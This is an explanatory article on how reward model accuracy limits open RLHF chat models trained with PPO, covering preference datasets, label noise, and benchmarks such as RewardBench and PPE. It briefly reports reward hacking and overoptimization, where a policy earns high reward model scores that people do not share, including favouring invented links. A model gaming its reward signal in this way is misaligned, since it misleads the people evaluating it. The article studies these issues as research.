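# Reward model accuracy as a limit on open PPO chat models

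## How a reward model steers PPO, and what its accuracy measures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between possible answers. Developers use it for qualities that are easy to recognise but hard to define, such as helpfulness or tone. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) traces the method's fame to the release of ChatGPT and treats it as one of several stages in training a current chat model.

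In 2023 and 2024, open research groups, which publish their data and model weights, reproduced the method from public components, training chat models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. A separate network, the reward model, supplied the reward by giving each response a single score. These reward models agreed only modestly with preference labels outside their training data, and many researchers came to see them as the limit on the whole pipeline's performance. Whether that view is right depends on how PPO uses the score during training and what the reward model's accuracy measures.

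### The SFT model and the preference pairs

PPO needs a competent starting point. A base language model, pretrained on web text, tends to continue a user's question instead of answering it. Developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training the model to imitate example answers, to produce the SFT model. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report that they got better results for Meta's chat models when they replaced millions of third-party examples with a smaller set of their own. They stopped collecting at 27,540 because the SFT model's answers by then often matched those their annotators wrote by hand, and they moved the annotators to comparing answers.

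Each comparison yields a preference pair, which is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Few open groups could pay for comparisons on Meta's scale, and most relied on a few public datasets whose labels came from very different sources.

Paid annotators labelled some of the preference datasets. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers from MTurk and Upwork chatted with a model and picked one of two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful and honest reply in ordinary conversations, and the more harmful one when their task was to provoke bad behaviour. For *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), human labellers compared answers that GPT-3 models had written using a text-based web browser. The labellers could see the supporting references.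 Annotators for HelpSteer, a smaller dataset from NVIDIA, rated each response separately on aspects such as helpfulness and correctness, and the difference in ratings determines which of two responses counts as preferred.

Other datasets take their labels from votes on web forums. Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, a guide to training a model on the question-and-answer network StackExchange, treats the answer with the higher user score as the preferred one. Stanford University's 2023 card for the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) describes a more careful rule for Reddit comments. Early comments collect more votes because more people read them, so a comment counts as preferred only if it was posted later and still has the higher score. Stanford also warns that Reddit's public scores lead to herding, in which a high score attracts more votes, and that the preferred comment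 need not be the more factual one.

OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled two of the most widely used sets, UltraFeedback and Nectar. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew four responses to each prompt from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 then scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with all four shown together to keep the scores consistent. Zhu, Frick and colleagues released Nectar along with a chat model in *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*. It contains GPT-4's rankings of seven responses per prompt. Each ranking yields 21 pairs, so the set's 183,000 prompts produce 3.8 million comparisons, according to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*.

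| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | Source of the preference | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's language models | Crowdworkers | 162,000 comparisons |
| WebGPT | GPT-3 models with a browser | Human labellers | 21,500 comparisons collected |
| HelpSteer | Language models | Human ratings per aspect | 9,000 pairs |
| StackExchange | Site users | User votes | Over 10 million pairs |
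| SHP | Reddit users | User votes and comment times | 385,000 pairs |
| UltraFeedback | 17 language models | GPT-4 scores per aspect | 340,000 pairs |
| Nectar | Language models and existing datasets | GPT-4 rankings | 3.8 million pairs |

Several of these datasets are still in use. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) includes experiments on HH-RLHF as a standard benchmark, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses the original UltraFeedback pairs as the baseline for new data collection methods.

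### Turning pairs into scores

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. The original layer predicts the next word; the new one produces a single number, the score $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The labels contain no such numbers, only choices, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect it with some noise. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the predicted probability of the labelled choice is

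$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the network's weights to make the labelled choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the pairwise loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted preference is σ(0.8) = 0.69 and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the predicted preference would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Equal scores give a predicted preference of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69.

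This loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores for the same prompt. The loss also pushes hardest on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. The strength of the push is one minus the predicted preference, which is 0.31 for the worked pair and 0.69 for its reversal. The formula has no term for a labeller's mistake, so a wrong label pushes on the weights at least as hard as a right one.

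Developers have made small changes to this method. Nakano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each answer. Touvron and colleagues had annotators record how strong each preference was, and required a wider gap in score when one response was clearly better. Both versions still use a large set of binary choices to train a model that gives each response a single score.

### What PPO does with the score

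In PPO training the language model goes by the name of the policy. It starts as a copy of the SFT model, and training runs in a loop: the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the policy's weights so that responses with better-than-expected scores become more likely. PPO also limits how far any single update can move the policy. The aim of the whole process is to maximise

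$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the responses that the policy π writes to prompts from the set D. The KL penalty in the second term discourages the policy from moving away from the SFT model. It averages, over the policy's responses, the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the SFT model. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. Touvron and colleagues used 0.01 for their two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones, and found that the penalty made training more stable and reduced reward hacking, in which the policy gets high scores from the reward model but low ones from people.

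The objective has a known exact solution, which makes plain how much depends on the score:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Take two responses that are equally likely under the SFT model and score 1.2 and 0.4. With β at 0.4, the ideal policy writes the higher-scoring one about seven times as often (e² ≈ 7.4). Halve β and the ratio rises to about 55. Real training runs stop well short of this ideal; Touvron and colleagues ran 200 to 400 rounds and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. But the formula has only three ingredients: the SFT model, the score and β. The human labels are absent, and so is any fact about whether a response is true or useful. The policy can learn only what the score rewards.

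In HH-RLHF, for example, crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that did not work, because they were not expected to check the links. A reward model trained on those choices can easily learn to score invented links higher, and PPO will then make them more common. The KL penalty slows that drift, but it slows every other change too, including improvements.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the main alternative to PPO, is based on the same formula. It rearranges the formula to express the score in terms of the policy, then trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran both methods on the same data as part of the project that produced the Tulu 2.5 models.

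### Accuracy, best-of-N and overoptimization

Reward model accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. Researchers normally compute it on pairs held out of training, where random guessing would get 50%. It requires no new labels and no PPO run, but it ignores how far apart the scores are. A pair scored 1.2 and 0.4 and a pair scored 0.41 and 0.40 can both count as correct, although PPO would respond to them very differently.

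A reward model's measured accuracy depends heavily on which pairs are in the test. Meta's reward model for helpfulness reached 80.7% on pairs where annotators called the chosen response significantly better, and 54.7% where they called it negligibly better or were unsure. Its overall accuracy of 63.2% is an average over the test's mix of easy and hard pairs. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on the clearly different pairs matters most for the chat model, which is plausible, but the overall figure doesn't show that accuracy separately.

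A reward model's accuracy also depends on who wrote the responses. It is measured on test pairs, but PPO applies the reward model to the policy's own responses, which change during training. Touvron and colleagues warn that accuracy can fall quickly on a new model's outputs. To prevent this, they collected new comparisons in weekly batches, using their latest chat models. A group that trained on a fixed public dataset had no new comparisons of this kind.

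Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model than PPO. A model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, without training the policy. This tests the reward model without PPO's own complications. Nakano and colleagues tried both methods on their largest model, using the same reward model. Human judges preferred best-of-64 answers to the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers 68% of the time, against 58% for answers from the model trained with PPO. Part of the gap may come from the extra computing that best-of-64 uses for each question, and part from the chance to browse more websites. Still, the two methods gave rather different results with the same reward model, so a disappointing PPO run is weak evidence against its reward model.

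Both methods can lead to overoptimization, which is training past the point where a higher reward model score still means a better response. Anthropic's researchers tested for it by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one and used the other as an independent check. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training scored the policy higher than the independent one did. The check is lenient because both reward models were trained on comparisons from the same crowdworkers. If both favored responses with broken links, for example, both scores would rise together and the check would miss the problem.

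### Meta's claim, and what "ceiling" can mean

The Llama 2 paper makes the clearest case that the reward model is the limit. Touvron and colleagues found that accuracy rose with more data and larger reward models, with no sign of levelling off. They called accuracy one of the most important proxies for the final quality of the chat model and concluded that a better reward model leads directly to a better Llama 2-Chat, provided that nothing else changes. Ivison and colleagues started from the same intuition, that more accurate rewards should produce a better policy.

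Meta is more confident than its argument justifies that, everything else being equal, a more accurate reward model produces a better chat model. It argues that there is no agreed way to evaluate a chat model as a whole, whereas choosing the better of two responses is unambiguous. Yet the same paper attributes the low accuracy on similar responses partly to annotators' subjectivity, which implies that the choice can be ambiguous. Meta's successive chat models don't isolate the effect of reward model accuracy either, because the team also changed the preference data, the prompts and eventually the training algorithm between versions. The claim may well be correct, but testing it requires experiments that change only the reward model.

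It also runs together several ideas that researchers express with the word "ceiling", and different evidence bears on each.

The most modest claim is that label noise caps the accuracy anyone can measure. Noisy labels are wrong, or nearly arbitrary because the two responses are equally good. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. If both groups were equally reliable and made mistakes independently, each would have picked the better response about 75% of the time (0.755² + 0.245² ≈ 0.63). A flawless reward model would then score about 75% on the crowdworkers' labels, and one that scored 70% would be much closer to perfect than it looked. These assumptions are crude, since people probably make mistakes on the same close pairs. Such a cap would limit measured accuracy without establishing how good the policy can become.

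Meta's claim implies a much stronger idea, that the reward model's errors limit how good the policy can get. The direct test is to swap in a more accurate reward model, hold the rest of the pipeline fixed and see whether the chat model improves. It might not improve even if the reasoning about PPO is sound. The corrected errors may be in responses that the policy never writes. Or the new reward model may rank responses well but give nearly identical scores to everything the policy is likely to write (low reward variance), which gives PPO little signal to learn from.

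"Ceiling" can also mean that the reward model matters more than PPO settings such as β, the choice of prompts or the length of training. This meaning is the most useful in practice to a small group deciding whether to spend money on better labels or more training runs. The reward model can matter more even if it sets no hard limit. If it does set one, the claim can still be false, because badly chosen settings may keep the policy far below that limit. The comparison also has to separate the reward model from the preference data used to train it. In the Tulu 2.5 experiments, the choice of data affected results most, while larger or better-scoring reward models barely changed the chat model's performance outside mathematics.

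## Measured agreement with held-out preference labels

Held-out pairs from a reward model's training dataset have the same prompt sources, response writers and labelling rules as the training pairs, so they are about the easiest test of the model. Even so, the open reward models of 2023 matched only 60% to 80% of the labels.

### Accuracy on the public datasets

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a separate reward model on each of three datasets, WebGPT, StackExchange and RLCD, starting each time from the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama model. RLCD has no human labels. A language model writes two responses to each prompt, one of them with an added instruction, such as to be unhelpful, and the label records which response was written with that instruction.

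Hugging Face demonstrated the full PPO pipeline in April 2023 with StackLLaMA. It trained a reward model the same size as StackLLaMA on StackExchange data and tested it on 50,000 held-out pairs.

| Dataset | Source of the label | Pairs used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human labellers | 19,600 | 61.5% |
| StackExchange (StackLLaMA) | User votes | 100,000 for training | 67% |
| StackExchange (Singhal and colleagues) | User votes | 100,000 | 70% |
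| RLCD | Instruction given to the language model | 40,000 | 80% |

The WebGPT model made more than three quarters as many mistakes as guessing would. Accuracy was highest on RLCD, the only dataset in which no person judged the responses. A reward model can do well there by recognising text from a language model that was instructed to respond badly, which is easier than predicting what a reader will like.

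Hugging Face defended its reward model's 67% accuracy by saying that the task is very hard even for people, and its labelling rule supports this. Each answer's score was the base-2 logarithm of one plus its upvotes, rounded to the nearest whole number, with an extra point if the questioner accepted the answer. An answer with no upvotes scores 0 and an answer with one scores 1, so a single reader's vote can decide which answer is labelled as preferred. Answers with 100 and 110 upvotes both score 7.

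*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how accuracy on HH-RLHF grew across seven reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The growth was roughly log-linear, so each doubling of the data or the model size added about the same number of points. Meta's helpfulness model, whose training mix included public datasets such as HH-RLHF, matched 72.0% of the HH-RLHF helpfulness labels. Anthropic had made the test somewhat easier by dropping every comparison in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest available preference.

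### Meta's private comparisons

Meta's results suggest that the small size of the public datasets does not fully explain these scores, though low data quality might. Touvron and colleagues collected 1.4 million comparisons, about 70 times as many as WebGPT contains, and held out 1,000 from each batch for testing. They trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and reported each model's accuracy by how strongly the annotator had preferred the chosen response.

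| Reward model | Test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Safety | Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |

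The safety model was right on 94.3% of the clearest safety pairs but averaged only 64.5% across all safety pairs. Its average would have been about 73% if the four grades of preference had been equally common, so most of the test pairs must have been close. This is partly because Meta's annotators compared two responses from variants of its own chat models, and such responses often differ little in quality.

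The table also shows that label noise cannot explain all the disagreement between the models and the labels. On the clearest helpfulness pairs, the helpfulness model scored 80.7% and the safety model 64.6%. Both were scored against the same labels, including the wrong ones, so the 16-point gap comes from what each model had learned. Accuracy was also still rising when Meta ran out of data, which would be odd if the models had already reached the limit set by noisy labels.

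Meta's 63.2% and the 61.5% on WebGPT come from tests with different pairs, and Meta's may have been harder, so the gap of less than two points doesn't measure the benefit of a million extra comparisons. The choice of pairs affects accuracy. When Anthropic's researchers restricted their own test to pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They suggested that good responses are harder to tell apart, that the training data contains fewer of them, and that two high-scoring responses tend to be close in quality. PPO pushes the policy towards high-scoring responses, so a reward model's accuracy on an ordinary test set probably overstates its accuracy late in training.

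Reward models from 2024 did not do much better on human labels. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Athene-RM-70B matched 67.9% of human preferences on English prompts. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward matched 61.6%, slightly less than the far smaller InternLM2-7B-Reward at 63.4%. On pairs with similar responses, Nemotron fell to 57.5% and InternLM2 to 61.0%. These tests did not use pairs from the models' own training datasets, so some of the disagreement may come from the change of data.

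### How often people agree with each other

Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 pairs from the HH-RLHF test set. The researchers called this poor compared with earlier work. They had chosen crowdworkers by spot-checking their writing and had not screened them for agreement. On the same pairs, Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained on crowdworkers' labels. This is possible because a model trained on many people's choices can average out some of their individual mistakes.

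OpenAI put more effort into its labellers for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. It hired about 40 contractors through a screening test, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A second group, which OpenAI recruited without the screening test to check its results, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening evidently wasn't necessary for high agreement, though it may have improved the labels in other ways.

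Expertise does not remove the disagreement either. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project in which people compared summaries of the same text, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time, and OpenAI researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points).

### What wrong labels do to measured accuracy

Suppose that every test pair has one response that really is better, and that the reward model picks it with probability $a$. Suppose also that a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong, and that these errors fall at random. The reward model matches the label when both are right, which happens with probability $a(1-\varepsilon)$, and also when both are wrong, with probability $(1-a)\varepsilon$. Its measured accuracy $m$ is therefore

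$$m = a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,a.$$

If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a reward model that is right 90% of the time matches 0.675 + 0.025 = 70% of them. A perfect reward model matches 75%, since $a = 1$ gives $m = 1-\varepsilon$.

Wrong labels also shrink the measured differences between reward models. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong, each point of real accuracy adds only $1-2\varepsilon$ points to measured accuracy. With a quarter of the labels wrong, improving real accuracy from 80% to 90% would halve the reward model's mistakes but raise its measured accuracy only from 65% to 70%.

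Nobody observes $\varepsilon$ directly, but agreement between annotators gives an estimate. For two people who err independently at the same rate, as in the rough calculation for Anthropic's 63%, the agreement rate $A$ and the implied error rate are

$$A = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

| People compared | Agreement | Implied error rate | Cap on measured accuracy |
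|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 24.5% | 75.5% |
| OpenAI's labellers, summaries | 72% | 16.8% | 83.2% |
| OpenAI's labellers, InstructGPT training data | 72.6% | 16.4% | 83.6% |
| OpenAI's second group, InstructGPT | 77.3% | 13.1% | 86.9% |

The cap on a perfect model's score is always higher than the rate at which labellers agree, because two people's errors lower agreement while only one person's errors lower the model's score. Researchers sometimes treat human agreement as the highest score a reward model could reach, but by this calculation that limit is too low. OpenAI's InstructGPT reward models matched 72.4% of the choices of the labellers they had trained on, almost exactly the rate at which those labellers matched each other. By the formula, the reward models' real accuracy was about 83%, roughly the same as a single labeller's.

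All of this concerns the test labels. Wrong labels in the training pairs can make the reward model itself worse, though removing them is not always best. In the summarisation project, OpenAI found that its less confident labels were less useful than the others but still worth keeping.

### Where the assumptions fail

The Anthropic estimate is the least certain. It uses only 320 pairs, so given sampling error, the agreement rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 68%, and the cap from about 70% to 80%. The pairs were probably also harder than usual, since the reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set. If so, 75.5% is too low a cap for HH-RLHF as a whole.

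The calculation also assumes that researchers and crowdworkers are equally reliable. If their error rates are $p$ and $q$ respectively, then $2A - 1 = (1-2p)(1-2q)$. If the researchers never erred, the crowdworkers were wrong 37% of the time, and the cap would be 63%. Meta's reward model scored well above that, at 72.0%, on Anthropic's helpfulness labels. Either the researchers also made many mistakes, or the 320 pairs were unrepresentative, or the crowdworkers' mistakes followed patterns that a reward model could learn.

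A more general problem is that errors are unevenly distributed. In the summarisation project, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sorted HH-RLHF validation pairs by how strongly ten reward models favoured the chosen response, and found that GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the labels in the top group of 500 and 16.4% in the bottom group.

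Uneven errors lower the cap. Imagine a dataset in which people are unanimous on 26% of pairs and choose at random on the other 74%. Two of them will agree on 26% plus half of 74%, which is 63%. The best possible reward model will also match the label on every unanimous pair and half of the rest, so its cap is 63% too, compared with 75.5% when errors are spread evenly. For two annotators drawn from the same pool, the cap must lie somewhere between these extremes:

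$$A \;\le\; \text{cap} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

For OpenAI's training labellers, the highest accuracy a reward model could reach is between 72.6% and 83.6%. The labellers' agreement rate alone doesn't show whether a reward model that scores 72.4% is almost as good as the labels allow or picks the worse response in a sixth of the pairs.

The assumption that labellers err independently is easier to check. OpenAI had several people label some of the same summaries, and taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with its researchers from 72% to 77%. If each labeller erred independently on 16.8% of pairs, the majority would be wrong on about 7.5%. It would then agree with the researchers on about 78% of pairs, assuming the researchers erred as often as a single labeller. If all the labellers had made the same mistakes, voting would not have raised agreement. The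 measured 77% is close to the 78% expected from independent errors, so independence is a fairly good approximation for summaries.

The assumption that labelling errors are random probably holds less well for open-ended chat, where annotators may share habits. OpenAI divided its InstructGPT labellers into five groups, trained reward models on labels from four groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out labellers, compared with 72.4% on those in the training groups. Random mistakes that were equally common in every group would not have caused this gap, which suggests that the reward models had learned some preferences particular to the labellers who trained them.

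A habit that all the annotators share is harder to detect, because it raises both their agreement with each other and the reward model's measured accuracy. If crowdworkers like longer answers regardless of content, a reward model that favours length will match more labels, and so appear more accurate, than one that judges content correctly. For some pairs, it hardly makes sense to call either choice a mistake, because readers want different things and neither response is better for all of them.

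### Reading a score between 65% and 75%

If errors are random and evenly spread, the formula can be run backwards to estimate how often a reward model is really right.

| Measured accuracy | Real accuracy if no labels are wrong | If 16.4% are wrong | If 24.5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 72% | 79% |
| 70% | 70% | 80% | 89% |
| 75% | 75% | 87% | 99% |

A reward model that scores 70% could therefore be wrong on three pairs in ten or on one in nine. The score does show that the model has learned something about the labels, since even 65% on a test of 1,000 pairs is more than nine standard errors above guessing. But a low score alone is weak evidence that the reward model was too inaccurate for PPO, and scores from different datasets are a poor guide to which reward model is better.

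Comparisons on the same test are more informative. Random label errors affect every reward model equally, so with enough pairs the more accurate one still scores higher. But the measured gap may be small, and software alone can produce gaps of that size. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a user who got accuracies of 42.9%, 47.6% and 48.0% for one reward model on one set of pairs by changing only the batch size, the number of examples the software processes at once. The developers of RewardBench, the testing tool, traced the variation to numerical differences inside the models and to flaws in how the software prepared the text. For instance, it sometimes cut off the end of a long response, where the reward model computes its score. After the fixes, a strong reward model still moved from 76.4% to 77.6% as the batch size rose from 1 to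 20, and the developers considered an error of 1 to 3% unavoidable. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a measured gap of three points could reflect a real difference of six points or no real difference.

Calibration gives some of the information that accuracy leaves out. A reward model is well calibrated if people choose the higher-scoring response about as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from the gap in scores. Suppose half the test pairs have a gap of 0.4 and the other half a gap of 1.4. A calibrated model will match 60% of the labels in the first half and 80% in the second, for an accuracy of 70%. Two-thirds of its misses are then in the first half, where the small gaps push PPO only weakly toward the response people rejected. A reward model with the same accuracy but large gaps on the pairs it gets wrong would do more damage in PPO training.

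Anthropic's researchers found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated on held-out pairs, and that those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident. They took this as a reason to trust the scores in PPO, at least on responses like those in the training data. When PPO pushed the policy towards much higher scores, they found significant failures.

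## Tests of reward models on data they were not trained on

During PPO, the reward model scores whatever the policy writes, often in reply to prompts from outside the preference dataset. A reward model that matches 70% of held-out labels from its own dataset will help only if it generalizes to other text, and the open reward models of 2023 often did not.

### How two early reward models transferred

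Touvron and colleagues tested two public reward models and Meta's own two on six sets of preference pairs. Stanford had trained one of the public models, SteamSHP-XL, on its Reddit dataset SHP and Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. Open Assistant, a volunteer project to build a public chat assistant, had trained the other on data that included OpenAI's summary comparisons and both kinds of Anthropic comparison. They also ran part of the test on GPT-4, instructing it to choose the better of two answers.

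| Model | Meta helpfulness | Meta safety | Anthropic helpfulness | Anthropic harmlessness | OpenAI summaries | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL | 52.8% | 43.8% | 66.8% | 34.2% | 54.7% | 75.7% |
| Open Assistant | 53.8% | 53.4% | 67.7% | 68.4% | 71.7% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4 | 58.6% | 58.1% | – | – | – | – |
| Meta safety model | 56.2% | 64.5% | 55.4% | 74.7% | 71.7% | 65.2% |
| Meta helpfulness model | 63.2% | 62.8% | 72.0% | 71.0% | 75.5% | 80.0% |

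The two public models scored between 66% and 76% on the sources they had trained on. Everywhere else they scored between 34% and 55%.

SteamSHP-XL matched 34.2% of the labels on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs. Random guessing would match about 50%, so the model had detected a real difference between the responses but preferred the wrong side of it. The prompts in these pairs try to provoke bad behaviour, and the chosen response is the less harmful one. A model trained on what people find helpful will tend to favour the response that goes along with the request. Suppose it does so in 90% of pairs, while the label favours that response in only 25%. If the model's choices and the labels are otherwise unrelated, they will match in 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 30% of pairs. In PPO, such a model would push the policy towards complying with harmful requests, which is worse than giving it no direction.

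Meta's models scored much higher, but they were trained on both Meta's own comparisons and the public datasets, so the helpfulness model had trained on data like that in all six tests. GPT-4's 58.6% on Meta's helpfulness pairs is a better guide to what a strong model could do without training on Meta's data.

Comparing Meta's two models with each other is more informative, because Meta built both from its chat models in the same way and varied mainly the data. On Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, the helpfulness model scored 72.0%. The safety model scored 55.4%, about the same as the small public models on unfamiliar data. Only a tenth of the safety model's training mix was helpfulness data, and its strong base model did not make up for that.

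### RewardBench and its early leaderboard

UltraFeedback and Nectar came without test sets, so by late 2023 many open groups were testing their reward models on older sets such as HH-RLHF. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, put the ceiling for accuracy on these older sets at 60% to 70% because annotators disagree, although Meta's 72.0% was already above that range. They built RewardBench from pairs of responses in which one is better for a reason a person can verify, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other.

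| Section | Pairs | Chosen response against rejected response | ArmoRM's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Mostly a strong model's answer against a weaker model's | 96.9% |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Mostly an answer to the prompt against an answer to a slightly different one | 76.8% |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal against a harmful answer, or an answer against a needless refusal | 92.2% |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or mathematics against a flawed version | 97.3% |
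| Prior Sets | 17,200 | Human choices from older datasets | 74.3% |

The overall score averages the five sections, with Prior Sets at half weight. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B had the highest score in the paper's results, 89.0%, far above the 60% to 70% typical of human labels, partly because many of the pairs are easy. For example, a hundred of the Chat pairs pair a response from GPT-4 Turbo with one from Alpaca 7B, an early and much weaker open model.

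Reward models from the main open datasets had serious gaps. Starling-RM-7B-alpha, trained on Nectar, scored 45.8% on Chat Hard, and only 23.9% on the subset where the wrong answer responds to a slightly different prompt written by GPT-4. It evidently favoured well-written answers even when they addressed a different question. UltraRM-13b, released with UltraFeedback, preferred the refusal for only 18% of dangerous requests. It correctly preferred the answer for 94.8% of harmless prompts containing alarming words. Like SteamSHP-XL, it mostly preferred the response that helped the user.

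High scores on the easy sections did not imply agreement with people either. A language model trained with DPO can serve as a reward model because the change in a response's probability during training works as a score. Used this way, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model scored 97.5% on Chat and 52.8% on Prior Sets.

RewardBench quickly became the standard test, and Ivison and colleagues used it to rate the Tulu 2.5 reward models. Scores rose just as quickly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists ArmoRM at 90.4% and INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a late 2024 model that made about half as many errors, at 95.1%. Some of that progress was real, since Lambert and colleagues had already found that only large models and those built on Llama 3 did well on Chat Hard and Reasoning.

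Other causes of the higher scores had little to do with judging responses. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that the correct mathematics answers put the result in a typeset box, while the wrong ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model could learn this difference in format without checking any mathematics. GPT-4 also chose some of the Chat Hard labels, which favoured reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models shared a base model or had trained on very similar data. As scores rose from about 80% to above 90%, results on newer benchmarks sometimes improved, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same.

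### Votes and checkable answers

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that does not use handmade answer pairs. Half of it comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. PPE uses 16,038 of these votes, cast by 6,120 people on answers from 20 well-known models. Ties do not count towards accuracy.

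The other half needs no voters because it uses prompts from five benchmarks with answers that software can check. These cover general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, coding and instruction-following. Four language models each wrote 32 responses per prompt. The developers dropped most prompts that a model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong. They then paired correct responses with incorrect ones from the same model, so that a reward model can't succeed by recognising which response came from the stronger model.

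| Model | Votes, English prompts | Votes, other languages | Checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 65.5% | 67.9% | 69% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 61.7% | 61% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 61.0% | 63.4% | 60% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.9% | 60.1% | 61% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 57.5% | 61.6% | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 55.2% | 58.4% | 56% |
| Baseline that favours the longer response | 61.3% | 58.0% | 46% |

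On prompts in languages other than English, Athene-RM-70B was 67.9% accurate, InternLM2-7B-Reward 63.4% and Nemotron 61.6%. All three were less accurate in English. ArmoRM, the leader on RewardBench, matched 60.9% of the English votes. Eight of the thirteen reward models tested, including Nemotron, by far the largest, did worse on English prompts than the baseline that favours longer responses.

Label noise explains some of these errors. Each label is one visitor's vote, and GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, matched only 67.8% of the English votes. But label noise can't explain the results on checkable answers, where software determines the label and the same reward models still scored around 60%. On coding, InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 44% and Nemotron 49%. Pairs with checkable answers are hard to judge because the reward model must in effect work out the answer.

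### RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* to remove several weaknesses of the original RewardBench. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions that people asked chatbots, which lowers the risk that a reward model was trained on them. In most domains, the reward model must pick the best of four responses, so random guessing scores 25%.

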